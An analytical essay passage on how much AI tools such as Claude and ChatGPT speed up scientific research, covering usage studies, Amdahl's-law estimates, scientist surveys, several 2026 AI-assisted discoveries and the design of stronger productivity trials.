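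Data analysis takes about 27.6 per cent of researchers' time but made up 33.7 per cent of Claude conversations and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Surveyed scientists considered generating ideas and gathering data more important to their results, but used Claude less for them. Use also varied widely between fields. Computer scientists are 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 per cent of the Claude Code sessions.

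Anthropic's researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much more science people could produce. If scientists made full use of what AI can already do, AI could take over 27 to 52 per cent of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38 per cent. Output would rise to 2.02 times its present level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. If AI could do all the work that isn't physical, output in these fields could rise 15- or 16-fold.

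Amdahl's law gives roughly the same numbers. If AI does 52 per cent of the work in no time, people have 48 per cent left, and they can finish

1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.1

times as many projects. A 16-fold gain requires them to have only about 6 per cent of the work left, which is conceivable in statistics. In a field where 40 per cent of the time goes on physical experiments, the limit is 2.5-fold however good the AI is. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) likewise identifies laboratory work as the limit on progress in biology and chemistry.

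Anthropic's researchers present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. Nobody measured statisticians' output before and after they adopted Claude. The figures depend on a language model's ratings of what AI can do, and the social science trial shows that saving time on data analysis doesn't quickly lead to more papers.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing, the main ways scientists absorb and pass on results, accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. In Nunn and colleagues' model, researchers gain far more from absorbing work sooner than from receiving it sooner, so help with reading might be one of AI's more valuable contributions. But message counts can't show whether scientists understood papers faster, or as well as they would have unaided.

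### Time saved and time spent checking

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists about how much time AI saves them. The researchers came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of this time on more research. If they work 40 hours a week, they now do 40 hours' work in about 33, which would let them do about 1.2 times as much in the same time.

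Scientists spend some of the time they save checking what the AI has produced. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains a little over five.

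About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. Weitzman's growth model and Amdahl's law both predict a shift like this.

These answers are scientists' own impressions, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Automated laboratories could shorten the backlog, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that they can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

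### A proof, a brain atlas and an enzyme

Three results from the autumn of 2026 show how much the speed of research depends on the time it takes to check a discovery. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, so a computer could verify every step. The result also settles two other central problems in mathematical analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture, whose three-dimensional case mathematicians had solved only in 2025.

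OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), so other mathematicians waited eight days for a proof that OpenAI could check in about one day. They can now rely on the theorem, but they still need time to understand the methods well enough to use them elsewhere.

In the same month, OpenAI, PerturbAI and the biomedical institute Scripps Research reported an analysis of a mouse brain atlas. The atlas records what happens in more than 7.7 million cells when scientists disrupt 1,947 genes linked to disease. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 AI agents compared these results with the scientific literature and produced leads for further research in 32 minutes.

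The research team estimated that one person would need between several months and a year to do the same work, but they assumed reading times and did not time anyone. They also compared reports by the group of agents with reports by a single agent. In the largest task, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Expert reviewers, who did not know which reports were which, preferred the group's version in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties. Using many agents produced fuller reports, but the reviewers judged how good the explanations looked, not whether they were true.

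One lead links disruption of the gene Dctn1 to greater activity in genes that produce cholesterol, which might be related to the death of brain cells. Only experiments can show whether this is right. If the experiments take six months and the reading would have taken another six, replacing the reading with a 32-minute analysis only halves the length of the project.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. People disagree about whether the find was new. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do (CNN, *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

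Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

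If the agents reached the result independently, this is an example of the duplicated research that lowers λ. If people steered the agents towards it, the agents deserve less of the credit. A laboratory test could establish what the enzymes do, but determining which explanation is right would take records of who knew what, and when, and of all the instructions the agents received.

### What a stronger measurement would need

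Nearly all these figures come from companies that develop AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured their own research, Anthropic and OpenAI studied users of their own products, and Google helped run the survey of 637 scientists. METR is independent, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Results that are unfavorable to the company behind them deserve more trust. One example is Anthropic's finding that its product did not lead to more papers.

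Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have estimating such effects.

Controlled trials avoid that problem but are becoming harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties at METR. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20 per cent slower. When the researchers tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The new trial therefore probably missed the people who benefit most, which would make the measured gain too small. The researchers also couldn't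 reliably record how long a task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once.

A better trial could give some laboratories improved AI tools a year before others, much as universities joined BITNET at different times. Nobody would have to give up the tools they already had. Every laboratory would need the same computing power for experiments, or researchers couldn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of more hardware. Outside reviewers who didn't know which laboratory had which tools could count results that other scientists had confirmed, rather than papers or lines of code.

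The trial could also measure the effect of communication by letting agents in half of the laboratories with the better tools read each other's notes immediately, while agents in the other half wait until publication. It would have to last long enough for other scientists to repeat the experiments, which in biology could take several years. By then the tools would be out of date, because many newer models would have been released.
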